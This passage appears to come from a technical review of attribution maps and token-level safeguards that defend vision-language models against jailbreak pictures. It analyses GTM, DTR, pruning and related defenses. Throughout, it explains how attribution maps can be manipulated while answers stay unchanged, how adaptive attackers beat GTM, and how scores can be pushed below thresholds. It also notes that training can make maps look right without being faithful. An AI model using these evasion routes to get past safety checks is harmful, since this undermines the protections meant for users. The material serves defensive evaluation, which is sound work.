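Better experiments can't remove every limit on attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used methods cannot in general show how a model reacts to small changes in its input. The theorems apply to methods that have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the (average) output at the baseline.
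- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

Two popular methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, have both properties. The theorems also assume that the baseline lies outside the small range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models includes many piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

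A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the real input is 1. Completeness then requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, regardless of the values $f$ takes between 0 and 1.

| Model | Score of the input | Effect of raising the input slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 halfway, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
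| Rises to 1.5 at an input of 0.75, then falls to 1 and keeps falling | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises to 1 halfway, then falls to 0 and keeps falling | 0 | Output falls |

The first three models have the same score but react differently, while the fourth has a score of zero but is still sensitive to its input. Someone who knew only the score could not tell whether raising the input would increase the output, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that, for any two ways a model might behave near the input, no rule based only on the scores can guarantee to tell them apart better than random guessing across all the models in the class.

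This result concerns what can be guaranteed. Integrated gradients can still beat random selection on a particular trained VLM, as they clearly did in the experiments by Schaumlöffel and colleagues. But a good result on one model can't be assumed to hold for another without testing. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in practice, on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

The theorems concern small changes to an input, such as those an attacker makes to a picture's pixels. Masking a token is a large change that may take the token all the way to the baseline, so the theorems as stated don't cover it. But integrated gradients can also fail when a token is masked, as the earlier example with the smaller of two numbers showed.

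The theorems do not cover methods that lack the two properties, such as cosine similarity, raw attention and GTM's score. The reliability of these methods has to be established in some other way, since falling outside the theorems is not evidence of it. An ordinary gradient, for instance, correctly describes very small changes but not larger ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. A safeguard's developers could mask the 29 tokens on the workbench note, check whether the unsafe answer stops, and compare the result with masking 29 random tokens. The theorems don't rule out such tests, but the number of possible combinations makes them difficult. Testing each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens separately takes 576 runs, but testing every pair takes 165,600, and redundant evidence may be spread over dozens of tokens.

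### Training a map to look right

Overlap with a human's markings is far cheaper to measure, which makes it tempting as a training target. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, reward a VLM when its attribution map falls inside a box that marks the relevant part of the picture:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{total score inside the box}}{\text{total score in the whole picture}}$$

If 60% of the total score lies inside the box, the reward is 0.6. The model also gets separate rewards for a correct answer and the right format. The training set for this stage contains 8,080 questions with boxes.

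The reward can rise because the model has started to rely on the marked region, or because the map has moved into the box while the answer still depends on something else. The second possibility is realistic because the map follows information from the visual tokens to the written reasoning and from there to the answer, but leaves out routes through the words of the question. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that evidence from the picture reached the answer largely through those words in the models they tested. Gong and colleagues say that their maps may not be the most faithful available, and that they chose them partly because they are fast enough to use in training.

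The maps were tested on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, with scores scaled so that the original picture gives 100 and a blank one gives 0. Removing the top 5% of pixels from COCO photographs lowered the score to 71, compared with 76 for the best alternative. Restoring only the top 5% of pixels to a blank picture raised the score by less than 0.1. These results show that the maps capture something about the model before training. They don't show that the maps still do so after the model has learned to push them into a box, because a measure loses much of its value as a test once training rewards it. Removing the highlighted regions from pictures shown to the trained model would be a better check.

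An attribution method can score much higher than another on plausibility without being more faithful, as with TAM and AttnLRP. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, describe their maps as more faithful, but their main table rates maps largely by how well they match labeled objects. On that measure, TAM, which was designed for VLMs, was far ahead of AttnLRP. Ky and colleagues and the *Saliency-R1* team tested the faithfulness of the same two methods by removing parts of the input.

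| Test | AttnLRP | TAM |
|---|---|---|
| Match with labeled objects (higher is better) | 16.7 | 39.1 |
| Score after removing the top 5% of pixels (lower is better) | 76.4 | 83.9 |
| Synergy (higher is better) | 0.102 | 0.081 |

The first two rows use COCO photographs but different models. AttnLRP did better in both tests of the effect on the output shown here, but the full *Saliency-R1* results are mixed. On COCO and a second collection, OpenPSG, AttnLRP was ahead in seven of twelve deletion and insertion comparisons, and TAM in the other five, including all four that restored only the top 5% or 15% of pixels. Someone choosing between them by looking at the maps would probably pick TAM, although the faithfulness tests slightly favor AttnLRP.

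These tests all used everyday photographs, diagrams, X-rays or artificial grids rather than harmful content, so they don't show which method would best find the tokens behind an unsafe answer. GTM's sliding-window experiment did use attack pictures, and comparing the sharp falls it found with GTM's scores would test the map.

A deletion test on jailbreaks would also need to track a different output. Yuan and colleagues measure how likely the original response remains, but an unsafe response can become unlikely because the model refuses, gives equally harmful advice in other words, or writes nonsense when the picture is damaged. Only a refusal or a harmless answer would show that the removed tokens had caused the unsafe response. The test would therefore have to generate and judge a new answer at each step, which is much slower than scoring an old one.

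## How an attribution map can change while the answer stays the same

In the workbench photograph, a slight change to the pixels might move the highest gradient scores from the altered wall to the pistol while the model still explains how to get around the law. A safeguard that masked the top-ranked tokens would then hide the pistol and let the unsafe answer through. This can happen because the answer depends on the value of the model's output, while a gradient measures the output's slope, which can change sharply even when the value barely changes.

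### A small ripple with a steep slope

A function of two inputs shows the effect:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + a \sin\!\left(\frac{x_2}{a^2}\right), \qquad a = 0.01$$

The second term is a ripple that adds or subtracts at most 0.01. Its slope in $x_2$ is $\frac{1}{a}\cos(x_2/a^2)$, which ranges from −100 to 100. Moving $x_2$ from 0 to about 0.00016, a quarter of a wave, takes the ripple from its steepest point to its crest.

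| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Gradient in $x_1$ | Gradient in $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.00016 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.00016 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, $x_2$ seems a hundred times as important as $x_1$. In the second, $x_2$ seems not to matter, although the output changed by only 0.01. In the last row, $x_1$ is slightly lower, which cancels even that change. A smaller $a$ makes the contrast more extreme. With $a = 0.001$, the output changes by 0.001 and the gradient falls from 1,000 to 0.

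Integrated gradients work well on this function. From a baseline of zero, the score of $x_2$ rises only from 0 to 0.01 between the first two rows, while $x_1$ keeps a score of 1. But how they divide the total between the inputs can still change. In the earlier example, where the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs 1.00 and 1.01 get scores of 1 and 0, while 1.01 and 1.00 get scores of 0 and 1. The map reverses even though the output is 1 both times and still depends on both inputs.

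### Why the gradient can turn

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain the effect through surfaces of equal output, which are like contour lines on a map. The gradient is at right angles to these surfaces. Where a surface bends sharply, a small change to the input along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output.

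For networks built from smooth units, they proved a limit on how far the direction can turn:

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(p,q)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $p$ and $q$ are two pictures with the same output, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, and $d$ is the distance between the pictures along the surface. Two nearly identical pictures can be far apart along a winding surface, so a small difference in pixels doesn't guarantee a similar map. Many image classifiers also use units with a kink, where the curvature has no upper limit.

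Having many inputs makes the problem worse. A picture for LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 color values, and tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the gradient. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) illustrates this with a simple model, a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a curve. In that model, every attribution score changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Only a more complex network can change the ranking, which alone determines the tokens flagged by a localizer that flags a fixed share of them.

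### Misleading maps in image classifiers

The first demonstrations used image classifiers. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) compared two networks that made identical predictions about the same handwritten digits but received the pixels on different scales, 0 to 1 and −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical maps. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gave different maps, because a white pixel is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second. Integrated gradients gave the same maps for both networks when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was an all-zero image, which is black on the first scale and white on the second. Applying integrated gradients to visual tokens also requires choosing a baseline, such as a zero vector or an average token.

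Ghorbani and colleagues examined 512 ImageNet photographs that a classifier had labeled correctly. Random changes of 8 color steps left the labels unchanged, but the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the attribution maps before and after the changes overlapped by less than 30% on average. Deliberately chosen changes had a much larger effect, and integrated gradients were the most resistant of the three attribution methods.

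Random noise is probably a smaller problem for a token localizer than this result suggests. The 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a typical input image for such a classifier, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. A patch in LLaVA-1.5 contains 196 pixels, so summing the scores within each patch could cancel some of the noise.

They also point out that each map is correct for its own picture. The gradient changes when the picture does, so the fragility comes from the network rather than the attribution method, and calculating the gradient more accurately would not help.

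Dombrowski and colleagues showed that they could make an attribution map resemble almost any other map they chose, while the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. This worked for all six attribution methods they tested.

Altering the model can also change the map, even when the image stays the same. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered classifiers so that their maps were misleading across the entire ImageNet validation set. Some classifiers produced maps that highlighted the edge of the image regardless of its content, and others swapped the maps for elephants and fire trucks. The alterations reduced accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, or 1 point when a correct label anywhere in the model's top five predictions counted.

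*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why an attribution map can change while the answer stays the same. Real pictures occupy only a thin slice of all possible combinations of pixels. Two models can give the same outputs on that slice but have different gradients in directions that lead away from it. For example, suppose every real picture has $x_2 = 0$. The models $x_1$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$ then agree on every real picture, so an accuracy test on real pictures can't distinguish them, even though their gradients in $x_2$ are 0 and 100.

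Heo and colleagues found that training can move a map far while barely changing the model's answers. A developer who builds a safeguard on downloaded model weights therefore can't infer from good benchmark scores that the model's maps show what its answers depend on. The finding also strengthens the concern about *Saliency-R1*, which rewards a VLM for maps that fall inside a marked box.

### Evidence from multimodal models

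Random noise can reorder the tokens in a VLM too. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied token compression, which speeds up a model by keeping only the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the text. They added noise of up to 16 or 32 color steps to pictures and asked LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL which objects were present. The noise did fairly little damage when the models kept all their tokens. It did more with compression, and the damage grew as the models kept fewer tokens.

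To find out why, the team gave the models noisy pictures but chose the tokens using the ranking from the clean ones. Performance returned almost to its level on clean pictures, so the noise had left the content of the tokens mostly intact but changed their ranking. Some of the original top 100 tokens dropped out, and some of the bottom 100 took their place. The ranking was still meaningful, since performance collapsed when the lowest-ranked tokens were kept instead.

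A safeguard that masks the tokens with the most attention could be just as unstable, even though compression removes the tokens with the least. The experiment tested only attention in one early layer, using harmless questions, so scores based on gradients or similarity may be steadier.

The heatmaps for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and supplied the image encoder for LLaVA-1.5, can be deliberately altered while its predictions stay nearly unchanged. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) reports that the overlap between original and altered heatmaps fell to 0.45–0.55 on ImageNet but only to 0.73–0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. Overlap here is the number of top patches the two maps share divided by the number that appear in either, so roughly 62 to 71% of the top patches stayed the same on ImageNet and 84 to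 93% on Flickr30k.

CLIP's heatmaps use cosine similarity between patches and words, so localizers such as RAI may have the same weakness. But CLIP has no language model that writes answers, the test required access to the model's gradients, and none of the pictures were chosen for harmful content. Babadi and Karimipour also don't compare their alterations with random noise, so it's unclear how much of the shift any small change would cause. Their text and table differ on which version of the alteration shifted the maps most.

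The closest evidence for a localizer inside a complete VLM is a test of GTM, a defense that masks the tokens with the highest gradient scores. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang and colleagues report that attackers who knew how GTM works reached attack success rates of up to 19% and 32% at two perturbation sizes, compared with 83% and 68% without a defense.

GTM therefore still stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but its earlier ASRs of less than 1% depended on attackers not knowing about the defense. A more persistent attacker might succeed more often. The figures also don't show whether, in the successful attacks, GTM flagged the wrong tokens or masked the right ones without stopping the attack.

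### Smoothing and what it hides

If the slope changes sharply between neighboring pictures, an obvious remedy is to average it over many of them. The best-known version, SmoothGrad, adds random noise $z_i$ to $N$ copies of the input and averages their gradients:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + z_i)$$

The ripple function shows why this works. The average slope over an interval is the rise divided by the interval's length. The ripple can't rise by more than 0.02, so over an interval of length 0.2 its average slope is at most 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. The slope in $x_1$ is still 1, so the smoothed map ranks $x_1$ first whatever the value of $x_2$.

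But the ripple is part of the function, and it sometimes decides the answer. Suppose the model refuses unless the output exceeds 1.005. With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output is 1 and the model refuses. Raising $x_2$ to 0.00008 lifts the output to 1.007, and the model answers. At this new value, the plain gradient in $x_2$ is about 70 and would flag $x_2$, while the smoothed gradient is at most 0.1 and would miss it. Adversarial perturbations also consist of small, finely tuned changes, so smoothing could hide the tokens that a safeguard needs to find.

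*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) measured this trade-off in image classifiers. Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on separate halves of a large set of photographs and compared their maps. As they increased the smoothing noise, the two networks' maps became more alike, but each moved further from its own unsmoothed gradient. With noise equal to 15% of the pixel range, the overlap of the top 500 pixels roughly doubled but stayed low, rising from 0.061 to 0.122 for plain gradients and from 0.085 to 0.163 for integrated gradients. They stress that stability between separately trained networks doesn't imply resistance to deliberate manipulation.

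Dombrowski and colleagues tested smoothing's resistance to manipulation on image classifiers. Smoothing largely recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures, and smoothed maps remained much harder to manipulate even when the attacker knew about the smoothing. Their version rounds off the kinks in the network's activation functions only when computing the map, so the network's answer stays the same. It needs one pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Smoothing can't repair a flaw in the underlying method, however. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad remained sensitive to the pixel scale wherever the underlying method was.

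In multimodal models, the nearest equivalent is *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), which combines logit lens maps from several transformed views of the same picture so that the result depends less on how the patch grid happens to divide an object. This should help with accidental instability, but an attacker who knows which views the method uses could account for all of them.

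Applying SmoothGrad to a safeguard such as GTM would slow responses. GTM's single gradient calculation adds about 0.2 seconds to a response, so running 10 to 50 of them one after another would add roughly 2 to 11 seconds. Noise may also disrupt the perturbation. If the model refuses on most of the noisy copies, the averaged map mainly describes refusals, not the unsafe answer the safeguard is meant to trace.

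### Sturdier encoders and second opinions

Another approach is to train the model to be less sensitive to small changes in the picture. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers that resisted adversarial perturbations also had more interpretable maps. Ye and Farnia mention a 2025 method that trains CLIP this way to improve its maps.

Steady answers do not guarantee a steady attribution map, though. The ripple function has a very steady output but an erratic gradient. To steady the map, training must also limit the curvature, which adversarial training may or may not do. A more robust image encoder should help most with scores such as RAI's, which compare visual tokens with words before the first layer of the language model. GTM's gradients also pass through the language model, which can add more curvature. Testing this would require replacing the encoder in a complete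 VLM and measuring how much the flagged tokens change, which none of the studies above does.

A safeguard could also compare two localizers and treat disagreement as a warning, but this check may miss errors. When Heo and colleagues altered a classifier to mislead one attribution method, the maps from other methods often became misleading too. Two gradient-based methods applied to the same model may therefore agree even when both are wrong.

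Using a second model seems to offer more protection. Babadi and Karimipour altered pictures to target one CLIP encoder, then gave them to a different one. The overlap between the original and altered maps was 0.44 to 0.58 on the targeted encoder and 0.59 to 0.86 on the other. But a map from a second model shows what that model responds to, which may not be what made the first one give an unsafe answer.

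Localizers can also disagree without any tampering. In the workbench picture, a similarity score might flag the 46 tokens on the pistol and a gradient score the 48 on the wall, even though both are working as intended. Masking only the tokens that both flag would then mask nothing, while masking all 94 would cover 16% of the picture.

It might be better to pair a gradient with a score based on removing tokens, such as ASTRA's random masks. The effect of removing a token is the difference between two outputs. If a small change to the picture moves each output by at most 0.01, it can move their difference by at most 0.02, even if the gradient changes sharply. This limit no longer holds if an attacker keeps the output steady for the full picture but not for the masked one. In Babadi and Karimipour's examples, maps from RISE, which also uses random masks, shifted along with CLIP's own heatmaps.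 They consider RISE a poor fit for CLIP even on unaltered pictures, so the examples are weak evidence of how stable removal scores would be in a VLM.

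## What happens when a safeguard acts only on the flagged tokens

No localizer flags exactly the right tokens, and the damage from its mistakes depends on what the safeguard does with the tokens it flags. Most safeguards that act on visual tokens take one of four actions.

| Action | Example | Cost of a missed token | Cost of a wrongly flagged token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: replace the token with zeros or an average | GTM | The model may still read the risky content | The model loses harmless content |
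| Pruning: delete the token | SafePTR, for a few layers | As with masking, and the missed token gets a larger share of attention | The model loses harmless content |
| Adding a risk signal | RAI | Little, if other tokens carry the signal | The model may refuse a harmless request |
| Reweighting: shrink the token or the attention it gets | DTR | The model reads that token at full strength | Harmless content becomes fainter |

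Lost or faint content is harder to notice than a needless refusal, because the model may fill the gap with something plausible. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DTR, which gives each visual token its own factor between 0 and 1. To show why one factor for the whole picture isn't enough, the team used a photograph of a man and a dog in a burning building. When every token was halved, the model added a fire extinguisher that wasn't there. When every token was multiplied by 0.3, it described a man with a remote control in a cozy room with a fireplace. The model also described a fire extinguisher with DTR, but the team rated that description as accurate, even though they had counted the extinguisher as an error in the halved version.

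### A 46-token object

Suppose the user asks how to build the object on the left of the workbench photograph, so the pistol now matters. The pistol covers 46 tokens. A localizer with a token-level recall of 80% and precision of 74% flags 50 tokens, 37 on the pistol and 13 elsewhere, and misses the pistol's other 9 tokens.

If the safeguard masks the flagged tokens, the 9 it missed may be enough for the model to recognize the pistol, since models could usually still name an object when only its inner tokens were removed. The 13 wrongly masked tokens cover about 2% of the picture. Masking them hardly matters if they show a blank wall, but it could hide the label on a bottle. If the safeguard adds a warning instead, 37 tokens carry the warning, the 9 missed tokens make little difference, and the 13 wrongly flagged tokens remain readable.

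Recall alone doesn't determine how many attacks a safeguard will stop. With a recall of 0.8 and independent errors, masking would stop an attack about once in 29,000 tries ($0.8^{46}$) if all 46 tokens had to be hidden, and almost every time if hiding half of them were enough. Real errors tend to cluster, for example along an object's edge, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two.

Precision also depends on how much of the picture the weapon covers. The 13 false positives are 2.5% of the 530 tokens that don't show the pistol. At the same error rate, the localizer would wrongly flag about 14 tokens in a photograph without any weapon. If a distant pistol covered only 6 tokens, the localizer would find 5 of them along with about 14 false positives, for a precision of 26%. Precision measured on large, central weapons is therefore a poor estimate of precision on small ones.

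### A fixed share or a threshold

These figures assume no limit on how many tokens the localizer can flag. A safeguard that always acts on the top 5% alters 29 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens in every picture. If one picture in 1,000 is dangerous, it alters 28,971 tokens in the harmless pictures and 29 in the dangerous one. It also can't cover the whole pistol, since 29 tokens are at most 63% of the pistol's 46. GTM uses this rule, and it lowered Qwen2-VL's score on two ordinary tests by almost 9%.

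A safeguard that acts only on tokens scoring above a threshold can leave harmless pictures unchanged, but it can also flag nothing in a dangerous one. If the threshold is 0.20 and a pistol's tokens score 0.19, the safeguard does nothing. Scores differ between models, so developers have to set the threshold again for each one. Compressing or tampering with a picture also shifts its scores, so an attacker can try to keep them below the threshold.

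A safeguard could first decide whether the whole input is dangerous and only then choose tokens. Jiang and colleagues provide a possible measure for the first step. They calculated how far DTR could push the model toward refusing by shrinking visual tokens, and the push was much larger for 100 harmful requests than for 100 ordinary ones.

### More refusals, but hardly less harm

DTR starts from a refusal direction. The team gave the model 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts, averaged the hidden states of the last token in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

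$$d = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

The further a hidden state lies along $d$, the more harmless the request appears to the model. If $x$ is the user's input, $x(\alpha)$ the same input with each visual token multiplied by its own factor, and $f$ the hidden state of the last token, DTR looks for the factors that minimize

$$\frac{f(x(\alpha)) \cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) - f(x(\alpha))\rVert$$

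The first term moves the model toward refusing. The second limits how much the hidden state changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. DTR then deletes the tokens with the lowest factors.

A token therefore gets a low factor if weakening it makes a refusal more likely, regardless of what its patch shows. In the workbench photograph, low factors could correctly single out the altered wall. The factors also depend on the question. For a picture of a grenade, they varied when the user asked how to make the object but were uniformly high when the user asked for a description.

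DTR lowered LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate (ASR) from 78.2% to 9.1% on the MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine an object with a written phrase. On the version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, it increased response time by only 10%. But DTR also lowered LLaVA-1.5's ASR from 47.3% to 7.3% on harmful requests with a blank picture, which has no risky tokens. RAI had the same success with blank pictures.

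The results on VLGuard, a set of harmful instructions paired with safe or unsafe pictures, show more clearly why a lower attack success rate doesn't prove correct localization. The team scored answers from the Llama 2 version of LLaVA by whether they contained a refusal phrase and, separately, by whether GPT-4o judged them harmful.

| Input | Measure | Undefended | With DTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, harmful text | Did not refuse | 66.5% | 7.4% |
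| Safe picture, harmful text | Judged harmful | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful text | Did not refuse | 77.6% | 25.5% |
| Unsafe picture, harmful text | Judged harmful | 11.8% | 6.8% |

On the 977 inputs in the safe-picture set, DTR produced about 577 more refusals but only about 16 fewer harmful answers. The attacks' success rate fell by 89% (from 66.5% to 7.4%) when measured by refusals, but by 34% when measured by judged harm. The paper's main text describes the larger drop as a reduction in judged harmfulness, but the detailed results show that it is based on counting answers without a refusal phrase.

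Refusing these requests is reasonable because the text is harmful. But the pictures are safe, so DTR must have triggered the refusals by weakening tokens that showed nothing dangerous. A researcher who looked only at the attack success rate would wrongly conclude that the localizer had found something dangerous in the pictures.

It is also unclear how DTR's small changes can have such a large effect. DTR's optimizer, AdamW, moves each factor by roughly the learning rate at every step. After four steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the factors should be between about 0.96 and 1. At 0.001 they should stay above 0.995, yet the ASR on one of the hardest attacks still fell from 56.9% to 22.8%. Deleting the lowest-ranked tokens doesn't seem to explain the drop, because Jiang and colleagues report that deleting anywhere from none to half of the tokens hardly affected the ASR. The code may do something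 the paper doesn't describe.

There is better evidence that DTR's ranking separates tokens with different effects. Setting the lowest-ranked tokens to zero made the model refuse more often. Removing the highest-ranked ones tended to make it give harmless answers without refusing, probably because it could no longer identify what the picture showed.

DTR may do less for newer models, which already refuse most attacks. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 86.6 on five safety benchmarks without DTR and 86.1 with it.

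### Four controls

Four comparisons would show whether a safeguard works because its localizer picks the right tokens.

| Control | Expected result with a good localizer |
|---|---|
| Act on equally many random tokens | The ASR falls much less |
| Act on every token except the flagged ones | The attack still works |
| Use blank pictures with harmful text | The localizer flags nothing and the ASR stays the same |
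| Act on regions that people marked | The ASR falls about as much as with the flagged tokens |

The most important control is removing random tokens. They should be removed in clumps as well as singly, since a localizer's flagged tokens are often adjacent and removing adjacent tokens does different damage from removing scattered ones.

Acting on the unflagged tokens tests whether the flagged tokens are enough to sustain the attack. If the attack stops, the flags may still be correct. In the original workbench attack, for example, a localizer that flagged only the altered wall would be right, but removing everything else would also remove the note and stop the attack.

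A safeguard that always flags a fixed share of tokens can't pass the blank-picture test as stated, but its developers can still report how much of its effect remains when the picture is blank. Human-marked regions work well for weapons and written instructions, but not for a perturbation that covers every pixel, because nobody can outline it.

Each comparison should report refusals, judged harm and accuracy on harmless requests, since these can diverge widely, as they did in the VLGuard results. It also needs roughly 430 separate attacks for each version of the safeguard to reliably distinguish an attack success rate of 5% from one of 10%.

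### Two studies of pruning that disagree

Researchers trying to speed up models have already run some of these controls. Developers delete visual tokens to save computation, usually without safety in mind. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about how this affects jailbreaks.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested eight methods based on LLaVA-1.5 in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026). Six select which tokens to keep. The other two, LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini, use query-based compression, which blends the whole picture into a few new tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) below is averaged over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K.

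| Method | Visual tokens removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.0% |
| Random pruning | 75% | 52.7% |
| Six selective methods | 75% | 59.8–63.2% |
| LLaVA-MQT | 99.3% | 46.8% |
| LLaVA-Mini | 99.8% | 32.0% |

Wang and colleagues explain the increase by the way attention works. Let $S$ be the unscaled attention that goes to malicious tokens and $N$ the attention that goes to the rest of the picture. The malicious share is then

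$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

If $S$ is 10 and $N$ is 30, the malicious share is 25%. Selective methods mostly delete background. If they lower $N$ to 6, the malicious share rises to 62.5%, although the malicious tokens haven't changed. Random pruning shrinks $S$ and $N$ proportionally, so the share stays about the same.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the set of tokens fixed. They varied how concentrated the model's attention to the picture was, and the ASR on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65% as concentration increased. They also report that removing the foreground lowered the ASR from 59.4% to 50.0%, while removing the background raised it to 65.9%. The background result adds little, because its ASR and its score on a science test are both identical to those of TRIM, one of the six selective methods, so it is probably the same run. The foreground result is a reason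 for caution about localization, since half of the attacks still worked without the part of the picture that was supposed to be dangerous.

The improvement from compression is harder to interpret. LLaVA-Mini represents a picture with about one token and LLaVA-MQT with about four. Both depend on trained components that LLaVA-1.5 lacks, so the training may account for some of the difference. Some attacks may also fail because the model can't read text in the picture. LLaVA-Mini matched LLaVA-1.5's average on four general tests, so it can still interpret pictures in general, but a separate reading test would be more informative. A localizer also can't choose among image tokens when one token represents the whole picture.

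Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, found that models can be made safer by deleting the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the second half of the user's text. The average refusal rate across three jailbreak benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 33.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.5% to 24.4% for LLaVA-OneVision, both open models. Deleting the most attended tokens instead made the models much less safe, and the results of random deletion fell in between.

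This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' findings, because several of the methods they found harmful also keep the tokens most relevant to the user's text. One difference is the layer at which pruning happens. FastV, which prunes early in the language model by deleting the tokens that receive the least attention, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on FigStep's test questions from 19% to 0%. When Gu and colleagues applied the same rule in layers 13 to 17, the rate rose to 29.5%. By those layers, the text tokens may carry enough information from the image for the model to recognize the request.

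The best layer is sometimes an early one rather than one in the middle. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was layer 2 on HADES, a benchmark that combines generated pictures, writing and perturbations. For LLaVA-OneVision, it was between layers 3 and 5 on all three benchmarks. The team chose these layers using a separate part of each benchmark. When they instead fixed layer 14 in advance, Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench rose only from 33.7% to 35.6%.

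The two studies also use different measures. Wang and colleagues count harmful answers, while Gu and colleagues count refusals. If pruning leaves a model unable to read a harmful instruction, the model neither refuses nor follows it, which counts in favor of pruning in Wang's study and against it in Gu's. FastV's refusal rate of 0% therefore doesn't show that the model gave more harmful answers. Running both measures on the same models and layers would show how much disagreement remains.

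Neither result makes pruning an attractive safeguard on its own. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on a text-reading test from 861 to 753 out of 1,000. Pruning alone raised refusals on the FigStep questions from 19% to 31.5%, AdaShield's safety prompt alone raised them to 72%, and using both raised them to 93.8%.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of background tokens. Wang and colleagues think they dilute malicious content, whereas Gu and colleagues think poorly attended tokens cause confusion that weakens safety training. A safeguard that wrongly flags background tokens could therefore help or hurt, depending on the model, the layer and the number of tokens it removes.

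Wang and colleagues based a reweighting safeguard for pruned models, Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), on their explanation. SAP scores each remaining token by multiplying the attention it gets from the text by its distance from a safety instruction. It then moves 60% of the attention on the ten highest-scoring tokens to about 14 randomly chosen tokens that the pruning had deleted. SAP lowered TRIM's average ASR from 62.3% to 50.2%, slightly below the unpruned model's 54.0%, and added about 2% to the running time.

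Most of the gain came from weakening the ten tokens. Restoring deleted tokens without weakening those ten lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.9% to 63.9%. The paper doesn't report the effect of weakening ten random tokens, and attention sinks could easily rank among the top ten. The reported reduction of "up to 62%" comes from a version that also weakens tokens in the user's text. When only visual tokens were weakened, the largest reduction was 25 percentage points.

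### Safeguards that need no map

A safeguard can also correct the model without choosing tokens in the user's picture. ShiftDC corrects the effect of the image as a whole. It has a model write a caption for the picture, then compares the hidden state $h$ for the real input with the hidden state $\tilde h$ for the same request with the caption in place of the picture. If $d$ is the direction that separates harmless from harmful requests, ShiftDC removes the part of the difference that points along $d$:

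$$h' = h - \frac{(h-\tilde h)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

If $d$ is (1, 0), $h$ is (5, 3) and $\tilde h$ is (2, 1), the corrected state is (2, 3). The request now appears as harmful as it did in text, while the second number, which may describe the picture's content, stays the same.

CARE works inside the language model. Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, switched off layers one group at a time and found that a few in the middle had the largest effect on safety, especially the small networks that work on each position separately. They then recorded the activity of these networks for attacks and for ordinary inputs and looked for directions $u$ that maximize

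$$\frac{u^{\top} C_m u}{u^{\top} C_b u}$$

where $C_m$ and $C_b$ describe how the activity varies across attacks and across ordinary inputs. CARE keeps the top 256 directions and removes them from the model's activity while it answers. The printed formula for this removal is exact only if the directions are at right angles and have length 1, which the calculation doesn't guarantee.

CARE does use a localizer during preparation, taking its recordings from the top eighth of tokens by relevance score. A localization error there can distort the directions, but it can't remove part of a user's image. A random correction gave almost no improvement, so the effect doesn't come from just disturbing the model.

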